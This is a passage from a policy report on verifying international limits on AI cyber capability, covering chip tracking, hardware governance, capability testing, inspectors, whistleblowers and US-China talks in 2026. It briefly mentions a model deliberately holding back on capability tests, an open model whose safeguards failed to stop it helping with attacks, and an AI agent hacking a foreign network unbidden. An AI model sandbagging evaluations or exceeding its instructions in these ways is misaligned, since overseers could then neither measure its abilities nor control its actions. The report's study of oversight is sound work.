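Harack and colleagues don't think anyone could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but they are optimistic about what five years of serious effort could achieve. They are less hopeful about AI inside mobile weapons such as drones, where they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. A model used for cyberattacks normally runs in a data centre, so it is the easier case, at least if its owner has declared the data centre.

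### Power meters and slow connections

Power meters can help check whether a log is complete. If the declared work accounts for only 70% of a data centre's electricity use, its owner has to explain the rest.

But electricity use is only a rough measure of computing. The energy a calculation needs depends on the format of the numbers, the data and how far the data travels inside the machine, and a cheat can choose all of these for its hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden computing a power reading cannot rule out. The amount is about 20 times as large in the worst case as in the most restricted case, in which inspectors also make strong assumptions about what the cheat is doing.

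Inspectors could narrow the uncertainty by repeating the declared work on their own chips and measuring its energy use. According to the paper, inspectors cannot do this today. Even if they could, their chips and cooling might use more or less energy than the equipment they were checking.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour a cruder method that needs no access to the owner's code. Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model can answer questions while sending out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run existing models but would be very inefficient at large-scale training.

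This could help enforce a cap on training, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do it with minor changes to existing technology. It would not stop a state from using a finished model against foreign networks, because the slow connections allow that kind of work.

### Chips that report or refuse

Chips could also provide evidence through attestation, in which a piece of hardware produces a cryptographically signed statement about what it is or what it has run. Nvidia's H100 has a related feature, a protected area designed to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner while a program runs.

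OpenMined (a nonprofit), AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated a related use. Harack reports that they inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from several organisations, without any organisation revealing its data to the others. He thinks they could use this approach at scale now for commercial models. He would not rely on it against the United States or China, because its designers didn't build it to withstand a determined attack by a great power.

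*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that attestation suits limited tasks on a single chip but isn't ready to verify a training run across thousands of chips, and that it still depends on trust in the chip's maker.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would go further and block prohibited work. A secure processor next to each AI chip would monitor the information going in and out and stop any computation that broke the agreed rules. If anyone tampered with the processor, the chip would stop working. The rules could limit the size of training runs, or require a model to pass a safety test before its training continued.

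Ammann, who co-wrote the flexHEG proposal, and Hastings-Woodhouse want the design to be public and any change to the rules to require approval from an agreed number of parties. That would prevent a supplier from switching off a customer's chips on its own, but it wouldn't protect a state that the other parties outvoted.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures and several other parts of such systems as open problems. Even with a working flexHEG, a huge training run would be easier to detect than a cyberattack, because a model attacking a foreign network may be doing the same calculations as one testing its owner's defences.

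### Proofs that reveal less

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a model meets an agreed standard without handing over the model. But these proofs take so much computing for AI that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expect only narrow uses unless there is a breakthrough. Cankaya treats them as a possible later replacement for the secure facility.

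*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation than a complete proof. When a model produces an answer, its operator commits to the values at every stage of the calculation by combining their hashes into a single hash. The checker then asks to see the values at certain positions. The operator can't substitute different values, because they wouldn't match the combined hash. The checker examines only part of the calculation, so the method is closer to a spot check than to a complete proof.

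These proofs cover only calculations that the operator has disclosed, so even a perfect proof that one model is harmless doesn't show that the operator has no other models.

The research on six verification tasks that Daley cites aims for "minimal disclosure", meaning that a checker learns whether a rule holds and as little else as possible, but even a yes-or-no answer may reveal too much.

But *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) warns that two parties who have coordinated in advance can use a tiny leak to pass on the most damaging fact available. For example, a single yes-or-no signal could reveal whether a military computing centre is out of action. Strictly limiting how much information can leak therefore doesn't limit the harm a leak can do.

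### Looking for undeclared computing

The methods described so far work only in data centres that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes secret data centres as the hardest verification problem.

Scher and Thiergart would start with the chips, because few companies can make advanced ones and tracking them from the factory is easier than searching a country for hidden buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to admit inspectors.

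Small gaps in the count would matter. If factories had produced 3 million chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 30,000 would be enough for the 100-day run in the example. Broken chips or poor records might explain some of the gap, but inspectors would have to investigate all of it. They would also have to find chips that factories sold before the agreement began.

Response times could help to verify where a chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't speed up the signal. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could use it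 to answer from another machine.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes these location checks as non-invasive and feasible with existing technology, although export officials don't yet use them. The checks can only detect a violation. A chip that stops responding might be broken, switched off or in a secret data centre, so someone still has to investigate.

States can also search for large sites from outside. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using satellites to look for cooling equipment and heat, and checking electricity use, customs records and large payments. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 29,000-chip cluster would draw about 40 megawatts. That is hard to hide, though a state could disguise the site as another kind of industry. A 16-chip cluster would draw about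 22 kilowatts and could fit in an ordinary office building.

Nobody knows exactly where between those sizes detection becomes unreliable. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of eight proposals for international AI agreements, found only one analysis supporting the claim that states could detect hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and little research on concealment. If the 10,000 figure is right, a state could hide a slightly smaller cluster and still complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in just over three days. Outside monitoring might therefore support a cap of 10²⁶ operations fairly well, but a cap of 10²⁴ quite badly unless inspectors also had a good count of the chips.

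### Testing what a model can do

To check a claim about a model's abilities, inspectors first have to know they are testing the right model. A developer could offer a weaker version for the test and use a stronger one afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a protected area of a chip and comparing the tested model's code and weights with those of the model in use. The technology for this is nearly available, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough against a well-resourced government.

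Even when inspectors have the right model, the main problem is that a test can show an ability much more easily than it can rule one out. If the model breaks into a simulated network, they know that it can, but it may fail only because they gave it poor instructions or too little time, or because it held back.

A capable model can also fail a test by chance. AISI gave each model ten runs on The Last Ones, a simulated network. If a model failed all ten, inspectors could conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate was below about 26%. A model with a 10% success rate would have about a one in three chance of failing all ten runs, but an attacker who used it for 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

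Nuclear inspectors could measure a physical property, such as the neutrons that distinguished banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI has no equivalent measurement that would reveal a harmful ability before somebody uses it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concludes that nobody can currently determine a reliable upper limit on what an AI system can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that models are still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them, although an agreement that slowed AI development might let the tests catch up.

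The claim that a model won't carry out attacks is even weaker, because it depends on safeguards that whoever holds the weights can often remove. Inspectors would have to confirm that only the approved version was running and then look at what people asked it to do. According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a prohibited purpose. To detect it, the checking facility would need the model's actual inputs and outputs, which would be among a military or intelligence agency's most closely guarded secrets.

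### Why a training cap doesn't limit cyber capability

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the chips used and how long they ran, but a model's cyber capability can keep growing after that run ends.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, is one way. It usually takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁴ operations and then added another 1% to improve its hacking, the extra training would take 10²² operations, which sixteen chips could perform in 18 days.

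A user can also give the model more computing power at run time without changing its weights. The model can then spend longer on a problem, try more approaches or run in many copies at once. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for each run on its simulated networks. An attacker with more money could allow more. Daley notes that this can give reasoning models new abilities without a new training run, which is why he doesn't regard training size as a permanent measure of risk.

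Developers also learn to train better models with the same amount of computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁴ operations would permit abilities that once took 8 × 10²⁴, about twice what Scher and colleagues estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better training methods as well as capping training. But a new method may exist only in a few people's heads or notebooks, so checking compliance with that restriction would be much more like looking for an exploit than counting chips.

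Finally, a state may not need to train its own model, because it could use an open one. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the leading open models it tested were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The two ends of that range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The gap was closer to seven months on the simulated networks, where a model has to sustain a long attack. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it used only a few networks. It also thinks its tests slightly understate what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

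The gap may not stay that small. AISI warned that its results don't show whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models at developing exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

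The models that lag behind are cheap to use. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models it matched or approached. An agreement between two governments to keep AI below some level of cyber capability would last only until somebody published a model above that level, because inspecting the two governments' data centres wouldn't bring the published model back under control.

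### Can AI be counted and capped?

Some critics reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, call it a "category error". In their view, arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, with "no inspectable change in inventory". States compete over computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which they think inspectors can count or limit. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, which they then edited.)

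They also expect China to cheat while American courts and regulators hold American companies to the rules. They would rather the United States develop AI as fast as possible and deny its rivals chips, software and expertise.

Their objection is strong for capability and use, but much weaker for large-scale computing, which needs chips that inspectors can count. Harack and colleagues therefore focus on chips, since data and algorithms are much harder to control.

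Under Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, officials would also need some idea of where chips are to enforce strict export controls that extend to chips already in circulation. The location checks proposed for export controls could later serve an international agreement.

They could answer that export controls need no cooperation from China and can be useful even when they leak. They give examples of how badly current controls leak, including the case of three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in 2025 over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If 30,000 chips evaded export controls, the United States would lose part of its advantage, but the same number could be enough to break a treaty's central limit. A treaty would therefore need much better tracking than export controls have achieved so far.

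Daley doesn't mention their article, but his proposal offers a different kind of reply, that agreements don't have to cap anything. The one he imagines only requires states to declare large training runs and let monitors follow them. A large run is visible enough to serve as a warning, and monitors can collect evidence before the model is finished. Baker and colleagues likewise include rules about what developers do with chips, such as a requirement to test powerful models before releasing them widely.

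A warning system can work with less thorough verification than a cap, because it still serves its purpose if one training run goes undetected. But it would also be less useful to a state worried about cyberattacks. The state might learn months in advance that its rival was training a more powerful model, and use that time to strengthen its defences. It would still have no reliable way to check how the rival was using its existing models.

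## What can people and institutions verify or assure?

A technician in a data centre may know that a model running there is attacking foreign networks even if the chips and power meters show nothing unusual. Staff can also tell an inspector who ordered a project and what it was for. But people misunderstand, lie and keep quiet, especially when their government punishes those who talk.

Relying on people has the advantage of needing little new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that states could have whistleblower programmes and staff interviews ready within a year, while most of the other methods they examined would need years of research.

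### Inspectors on site

An inspector can notice a room that is missing from the floor plan, ask what it is for, and compare the answer with the paperwork. Even false declarations are useful, because the state has to keep its lies consistent. Baker cites Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor.

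Nuclear inspectors can also look for physical traces. They took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. Computing leaves no such traces, so AI inspectors would depend more on records and conversation.

Inspectors might learn more by staying on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests placing full-time auditors in the AI organisations most able to break an agreement. A resident auditor could notice that a team had moved to another building or that a project had vanished from the budget. But an auditor who stays for years will also learn trade secrets and may become too friendly with the staff.

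States have ways to limit spying by inspectors. Under the START I arms reduction treaty, the host escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and checked their equipment. The inspectors could in turn test the equipment for sabotage. The IAEA reported in 1998 that it knew of no substantiated leak of confidential inspection data since 1970. That is the agency's own account, but it suggests the CIA's reported use of inspections to spy in Iraq was unusual.

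Hosts can also use escorts and delays to keep inspectors away from a site until staff have cleared it, and software can be removed much faster than centrifuges. To prevent this, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, with no right of refusal. No member has used this power. Demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation, which probably puts governments off. An AI agreement could make some surprise visits routine and choose the sites at random, so nobody would have to accuse anyone.

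### Interviews and whistleblowers

An interviewer can ask about a project's purpose, which often distinguishes a cyberattack from a defensive test. Employees interviewed separately may agree on a cover story but contradict each other about ordinary details, such as who manages them or when the work began.

How candid employees are in interviews depends heavily on who else is present. Scher and Thiergart want interviews held on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that the employee's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A government official could stop an inspector from recruiting the employee as a spy, but few employees would admit to a violation in front of one. An observer from a third country would be less intimidating, although the employee might still fear retaliation against family at home.

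Lie detectors don't solve this problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. A suspicious result might justify more questions but not an accusation. Baker and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse better lie detectors by using them to find whistleblowers.

A whistleblower can reveal a violation that nobody thought to ask about. Scher and colleagues think that people working on a secret AI project may come forward because they fear the technology themselves. Money could encourage others. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Paying only after investigators confirm a report gives people less reason to invent one. But Scher and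 colleagues concede that states may see this as paying their citizens to defect.

An international whistleblower would need more protection than a bank employee who reports misconduct. Scher and Thiergart call for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and for asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would extend asylum to the whistleblower's family, whom a government could otherwise punish. The channels should accept only evidence of a breach. Otherwise, rivals could use them to collect military secrets, and governments would have good reason to block them.

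Informants can also do great harm by lying. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his false account to argue for the 2003 invasion, although American intelligence officers had never properly questioned him. Inspectors should therefore still be able to test an informant's story when the informant's identity is protected.

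### Can people be relied on in closed political systems?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty had no inspection system. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons facility, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders couldn't determine which explanation was correct.

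Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States in 1992. They could explain what the laboratories were for, which the anthrax outbreak alone had not shown.

Pasechnik's defection is often taken as evidence that people will eventually talk, but it took a long time. Suppose an average of 20,000 people worked on the programme for 16 years before he left. That is one major defection in 320,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret cyber unit with 200 staff would have one every 1,600 years. The calculation is crude, because most employees didn't know the full purpose of their work and few could travel abroad. Still, an agreement shouldn't depend on somebody defecting from a small team.

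An insider whose conscience moves them to defect also needs an opportunity. Pasechnik defected during a business trip to France. Interviews abroad and international conferences would give other insiders a similar chance, but a government could try to prevent defections by sending only its most trusted staff or keeping their families at home.

Automation may make whistleblowers even less likely to expose a violation. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If AI models find most of the flaws and write most of the exploits, a state will need fewer people and can choose them more carefully.

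Whistleblowing would also put unequal pressure on the United States and China. A company engineer in California can contact a journalist or a member of Congress more safely than an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory can. A lack of reports from a closed system is weak evidence of compliance, so the United States might accept whistleblower channels but still insist on inspections in China. A detailed report from an insider is still valuable if inspectors can check it.

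### Tracking key people

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Monitors could watch AI researchers for similar signs. A group of specialists who stop publishing, leave their companies and move to the same city may be worth investigating, even if no large data centre appears nearby.

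This could reveal research that uses too few chips for inspectors to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

The same paper estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to advancing frontier AI. Counting only technical staff at the leading companies reduces the number to thousands, while including every software engineer and AI chip company employee raises it to tens of millions. Monitors could plausibly follow the careers of a few thousand people, but that would tell them little about a hacker who uses a downloaded model and has never worked for an AI company.

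A register of key AI researchers also endangers the people on it. Between 2010 and 2020, assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. A rival intelligence service could use the register to choose whom to recruit, threaten or kill, and the researchers' own government could use it to stop them from travelling. Monitors should rely on published work and job changes where they can, and keep any fuller register away from national governments.

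### Intelligence agencies and a joint secretariat

The IAEA has investigated four countries that turned out to have undeclared nuclear facilities, and its ordinary procedures didn't prompt any of those investigations. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, according to Baker, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the 1991 Gulf War.

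Wasil and colleagues credit an exiled opposition group with exposing Iran's programme in 2002, while Baker sees a good case that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. Either way, the information came from outside the inspection system.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit insiders, but they choose what to share and when. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's suspected reactor only after Israel had bombed it. Intelligence agencies also have reason to hide how they know something, which makes it easy for the accused state to call the evidence a forgery.

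An international secretariat can make a tip more credible by sending its own inspectors. It can also compare a state's declarations over many years, which sensors at a single site cannot do. For example, early IAEA inspections in North Korea found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

A secretariat for AI would need staff from rival countries, and some of them would probably report to their own intelligence services. It should therefore limit who sees a tip and keep an informant's name from officials of the accused state. Verification would also take money and time. The IAEA spent about $150 million on it in 2022. For 2021, 132 states were under the agency's stronger inspection rules, and it was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared nuclear activities.

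The agreement on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues propose would rely mainly on its members for intelligence, which would leave smaller states dependent on what Washington and Beijing chose to reveal. Cyber operations would make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart expect outsiders to notice a powerful model used throughout an economy, but they say its use for AI development or cyber operations may be hard to detect.

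### Scientists who test the methods first

In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both sides of the Cold War studied how countries could share data to detect underground nuclear tests. Over two decades, they ran three large trials with stations around the world. No comprehensive test ban existed yet, so they didn't judge compliance. When governments negotiated a ban in the 1990s, they could start from methods that scientists from many countries had already tested together.

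The monitoring network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, according to Baker, even though the treaty has never entered into force. Technical cooperation can therefore begin before governments agree on limits and continue if the agreement stalls.

Unofficial exchanges can move faster than official diplomacy. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismologists and their instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The arrangement showed that Moscow was willing to accept foreign monitors there, something diplomats had struggled to establish.

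*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop whose participants proposed similar exchanges for AI. Companies or governments could share accident reports, test each other's models for weaknesses and rehearse a crisis together. Shoker and colleagues think this is feasible because safety research is largely separate from research into making models more powerful, and companies are often willing to publish safety research.

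That separation is weaker for cyber operations. A good test of whether a model can break into networks contains working attack problems, and a rival may learn from the results which methods succeed. Governments might also send intelligence officers as delegates, or forbid their scientists to discuss anything useful. Scientists could start with simulated networks and old flaws that have been repaired. They would learn whether both sides measure danger the same way, but not what either side is doing in secret.

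### Promises about conduct

Because inspectors can't observe future conduct, a government may try to reassure rivals by changing who makes its decisions and which actions require permission. Patell and Guest examine several such measures for the United States. The table extends their analysis with assessments of how much of each measure a rival could see and how easily the government could reverse it.

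| Measure | What a rival can see | How a government can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing cautious officials | Names and careers, but not private advice | Dismiss them, often at once |
| Internal rules for military AI | Published rules, but not daily practice | Issue new rules, possibly in secret |
| Legislative oversight of secret programmes | The law, but not the classified reports | Change the law or use its exceptions |
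| Legislative limits on force | The law and public votes | Change the law or argue that it doesn't apply |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | What participants say | Stop sending them |
| Seats or vetoes in a shared body | Membership, attendance and some votes | Leave or ignore the body |

Appointments are easy to see and to undo. A defence secretary who has spent a career arguing for restraint may reassure a rival, but only until the president appoints someone else.

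Rules for military AI could limit who may use a model without its safeguards, and require an audit whenever someone removes them. A rule that several departments must follow would take longer to break than a promise by one official. Announcing the rule could backfire, though, because a rival might conclude that the weapons it covers are nearly ready.

The most sensitive American weapons belong to Special Access Programs, which tightly restrict who may know about them. For some of these programs, the defence secretary can limit reporting to a few senior members and staff of the congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest banning that exception for weapons derived from AI. More members of Congress could then object, but a rival state would have to trust that those members had received accurate reports and would be willing to act on them.

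Limits on force are more public, and administrations have found ways around them. An American president must report a use of force to Congress within 48 hours and normally end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under this law. A 2014 reform bill would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a cyberattack run by AI, which could involve no soldiers in combat and end within hours.

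The rules on covert action have gaps too. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before an operation starts, but can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress, or delay it and explain later. Patell and Guest propose a firm deadline for notice. The deadline would not cover all secret hacking, because a 2018 law treats clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which are exempt from the covert-action rules.

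These measures would provide less reassurance in a country where the legislature can't defy its leader. If the United States and China both promised legislative oversight, China's promise would be less reassuring, so China might have to offer something else, such as more access for inspectors or a larger role for a shared body.

Unofficial dialogues can operate in either system. They let each side ask what a new policy means and learn whether anyone believes its assurances. A sudden refusal to attend may also be an early warning. However, participants can't commit their governments, and a government can use them to pass on misleading reassurances.

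A vote in a shared body gives a state a formal right that a dialogue doesn't. The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. A similar board for AI could give middle powers a voice without letting them outvote the leading states on everything.

A veto can't force another state to cooperate. The US-Russian commission that oversaw New START worked by consensus, so each government could block any decision, but the commission stopped meeting after October 2021, more than a year before Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. A vote in a body overseeing an AI treaty would be harder to ignore if the body also controlled something its members needed, such as permission to run their AI chips.

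### A suspected cyber programme

Suppose two states have agreed to declare every site where they use AI to prepare or carry out cyberattacks. Before any new evidence arrives, a joint secretariat estimates a 5% chance that one of them has an undeclared programme. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

An engineer then reports through a protected channel that a data centre registered for weather forecasting is running attacks. Inspectors separately interview two of its employees, who give conflicting accounts of their work. Finally, the inspectors visit the data centre and find that forecasting accounts for only part of its computing.

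Each piece of evidence should raise the estimate in line with how much more likely that evidence would be if the programme existed than if it did not. The engineer's tip is ten times as likely if the programme exists, so it multiplies the odds by ten, from 5:95 to about 50:95.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the programme exists | Chance of seeing it if not | Assessed probability afterwards |
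|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 5% |
| Tip | 30% | 3% | 34% |
| Conflicting interviews | 60% | 20% | 61% |
| Unexplained computing | 50% | 10% | 89% |

Without the tip and the interviews, the same discovery at the data centre would have raised the probability from 5% to only 21%, because data centres often have innocent reasons for poor records. Inspectors also might never have visited a weather-forecasting site.

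If the inspectors had found nothing wrong, the probability would have fallen from 61% to 47%. The drop is small because the state might have moved the work before they arrived. If shorter notice had raised the chance of catching a real programme from 50% to 80%, a clean visit would have reduced the probability to 26%.

The source of the tip matters just as much. If it came from a rival intelligence service with a reason to invent it, the chance of receiving such a tip about an innocent state might be 15% instead of 3%. The same interviews and visit would then leave the probability at 61%. The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If one of the two employees had sent the tip, the interviews would add much less evidence.

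If the secretariat accused a state based on an 89% probability of a violation, there would still be about a one in nine chance that the state was innocent. The unexplained computing might be secret but permitted defensive work, and inspectors might have to read the model's inputs and outputs to find out. The two states could agree in advance on what each probability permits, such as a second visit above 50% and a formal accusation only above 95%.

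## What have governments agreed on AI and cyber operations so far?

By the end of November 2026, governments had agreed on voluntary rules for conduct in cyberspace, a US-China statement about human control of nuclear weapons, a US-China dialogue on AI and a plan for a channel to report AI incidents. None of these is a treaty. They don't limit what a state may build, and no inspectors check compliance. American officials also described a new understanding with China on military AI, but it has no published text.

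### Rules of conduct at the United Nations

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. A state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, or harm the teams that respond to computer emergencies there. It should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber operations. It should also help other states that ask for assistance when their critical infrastructure is under attack. In Resolution 70/237, the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the group's report.

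The norms are voluntary. International law, including the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, does bind states in cyberspace, but governments disagree about how it applies.

The norms regulate conduct, whatever tools are used, so they already cover an attack carried out by an AI model. But the norm on infrastructure concerns intentional damage that breaches international law, and the norm on territory concerns what a state knowingly allows. So if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) breaks into a foreign network without being told to, its home state may not have breached either norm.

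No UN body investigates suspected breaches, so a victim has to gather its own evidence and persuade others.

States other than the United States and China have more of a voice in the UN process than in any of the other arrangements. A working group open to all UN members discussed the norms from 2021 to 2025, and a permanent body called the Global Mechanism has since replaced it. The new body works by consensus, so any state, from a small one to the United States or China, can block a text it dislikes. The working group also created a directory of national contact points that governments can use to reach each other during a cyber incident.

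### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Peru and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The article reports that China's official summary echoed this wording. This was the two governments' first joint commitment of this kind on AI and nuclear arms.

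The 2024 statement was political, and either government could abandon it without breaking a treaty. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but haven't yet made formal commitments to renounce it. The 2024 statement is probably more believable because neither government seems to have wanted to hand that decision to an algorithm anyway. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of how they would treat a limit that required them to give up something they wanted.

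The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. Lonergan, writing in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks (2026), points out that AI could still distort that decision by producing false warnings or recommending escalation. The statement also does not prohibit either state from using AI to attack the other's nuclear command network.

Verification would be very difficult, because an inspector who learned enough about a nuclear command system to confirm that humans control it might also learn how to disrupt it. No other states took part, although a mistaken nuclear launch could harm many of them.

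### The dialogue and the incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would start a dialogue on AI. According to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two leaders agreed to hold another round and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Bessent said future discussions could address dangers such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to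 non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The arrangement leaves out most of what a warning system needs, including which incidents a government should report, how soon, and to whom. Two days before the leaders met again in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report from the day of the meeting, said the details were still to be settled in the coming days.

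Each government could easily check whether the other attends meetings and answers messages, but not whether it reports every serious incident, because the incidents a government most wants to hide are the ones its rival hasn't noticed.

The dialogue also grew out of trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, neither of whom runs military cyber operations. A separate memorandum planned between the U.S. and Chinese armed forces, on crisis communication and prevention, may therefore matter as much for those operations. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two forces agreed to sign it as soon as possible.

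Other countries do not take part in the US-China dialogue. When a journalist asked in September whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wants the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But in October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the UN can change the rules that China and the US propose. Otherwise, other states would only be asked to approve rules that the two powers had already written.

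### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not mention military AI. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

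The table compares how the two governments described the September and November meetings. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **September:** dialogue | An "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An AI dialogue on risks and benefits |
| **September:** next round | By November | In November |
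| **September:** channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| **November:** human control | Required for major military operations | Required for AI in general |
| **November:** next steps | "Joint guardrails", without details | More communication and coordination on AI safety risks |

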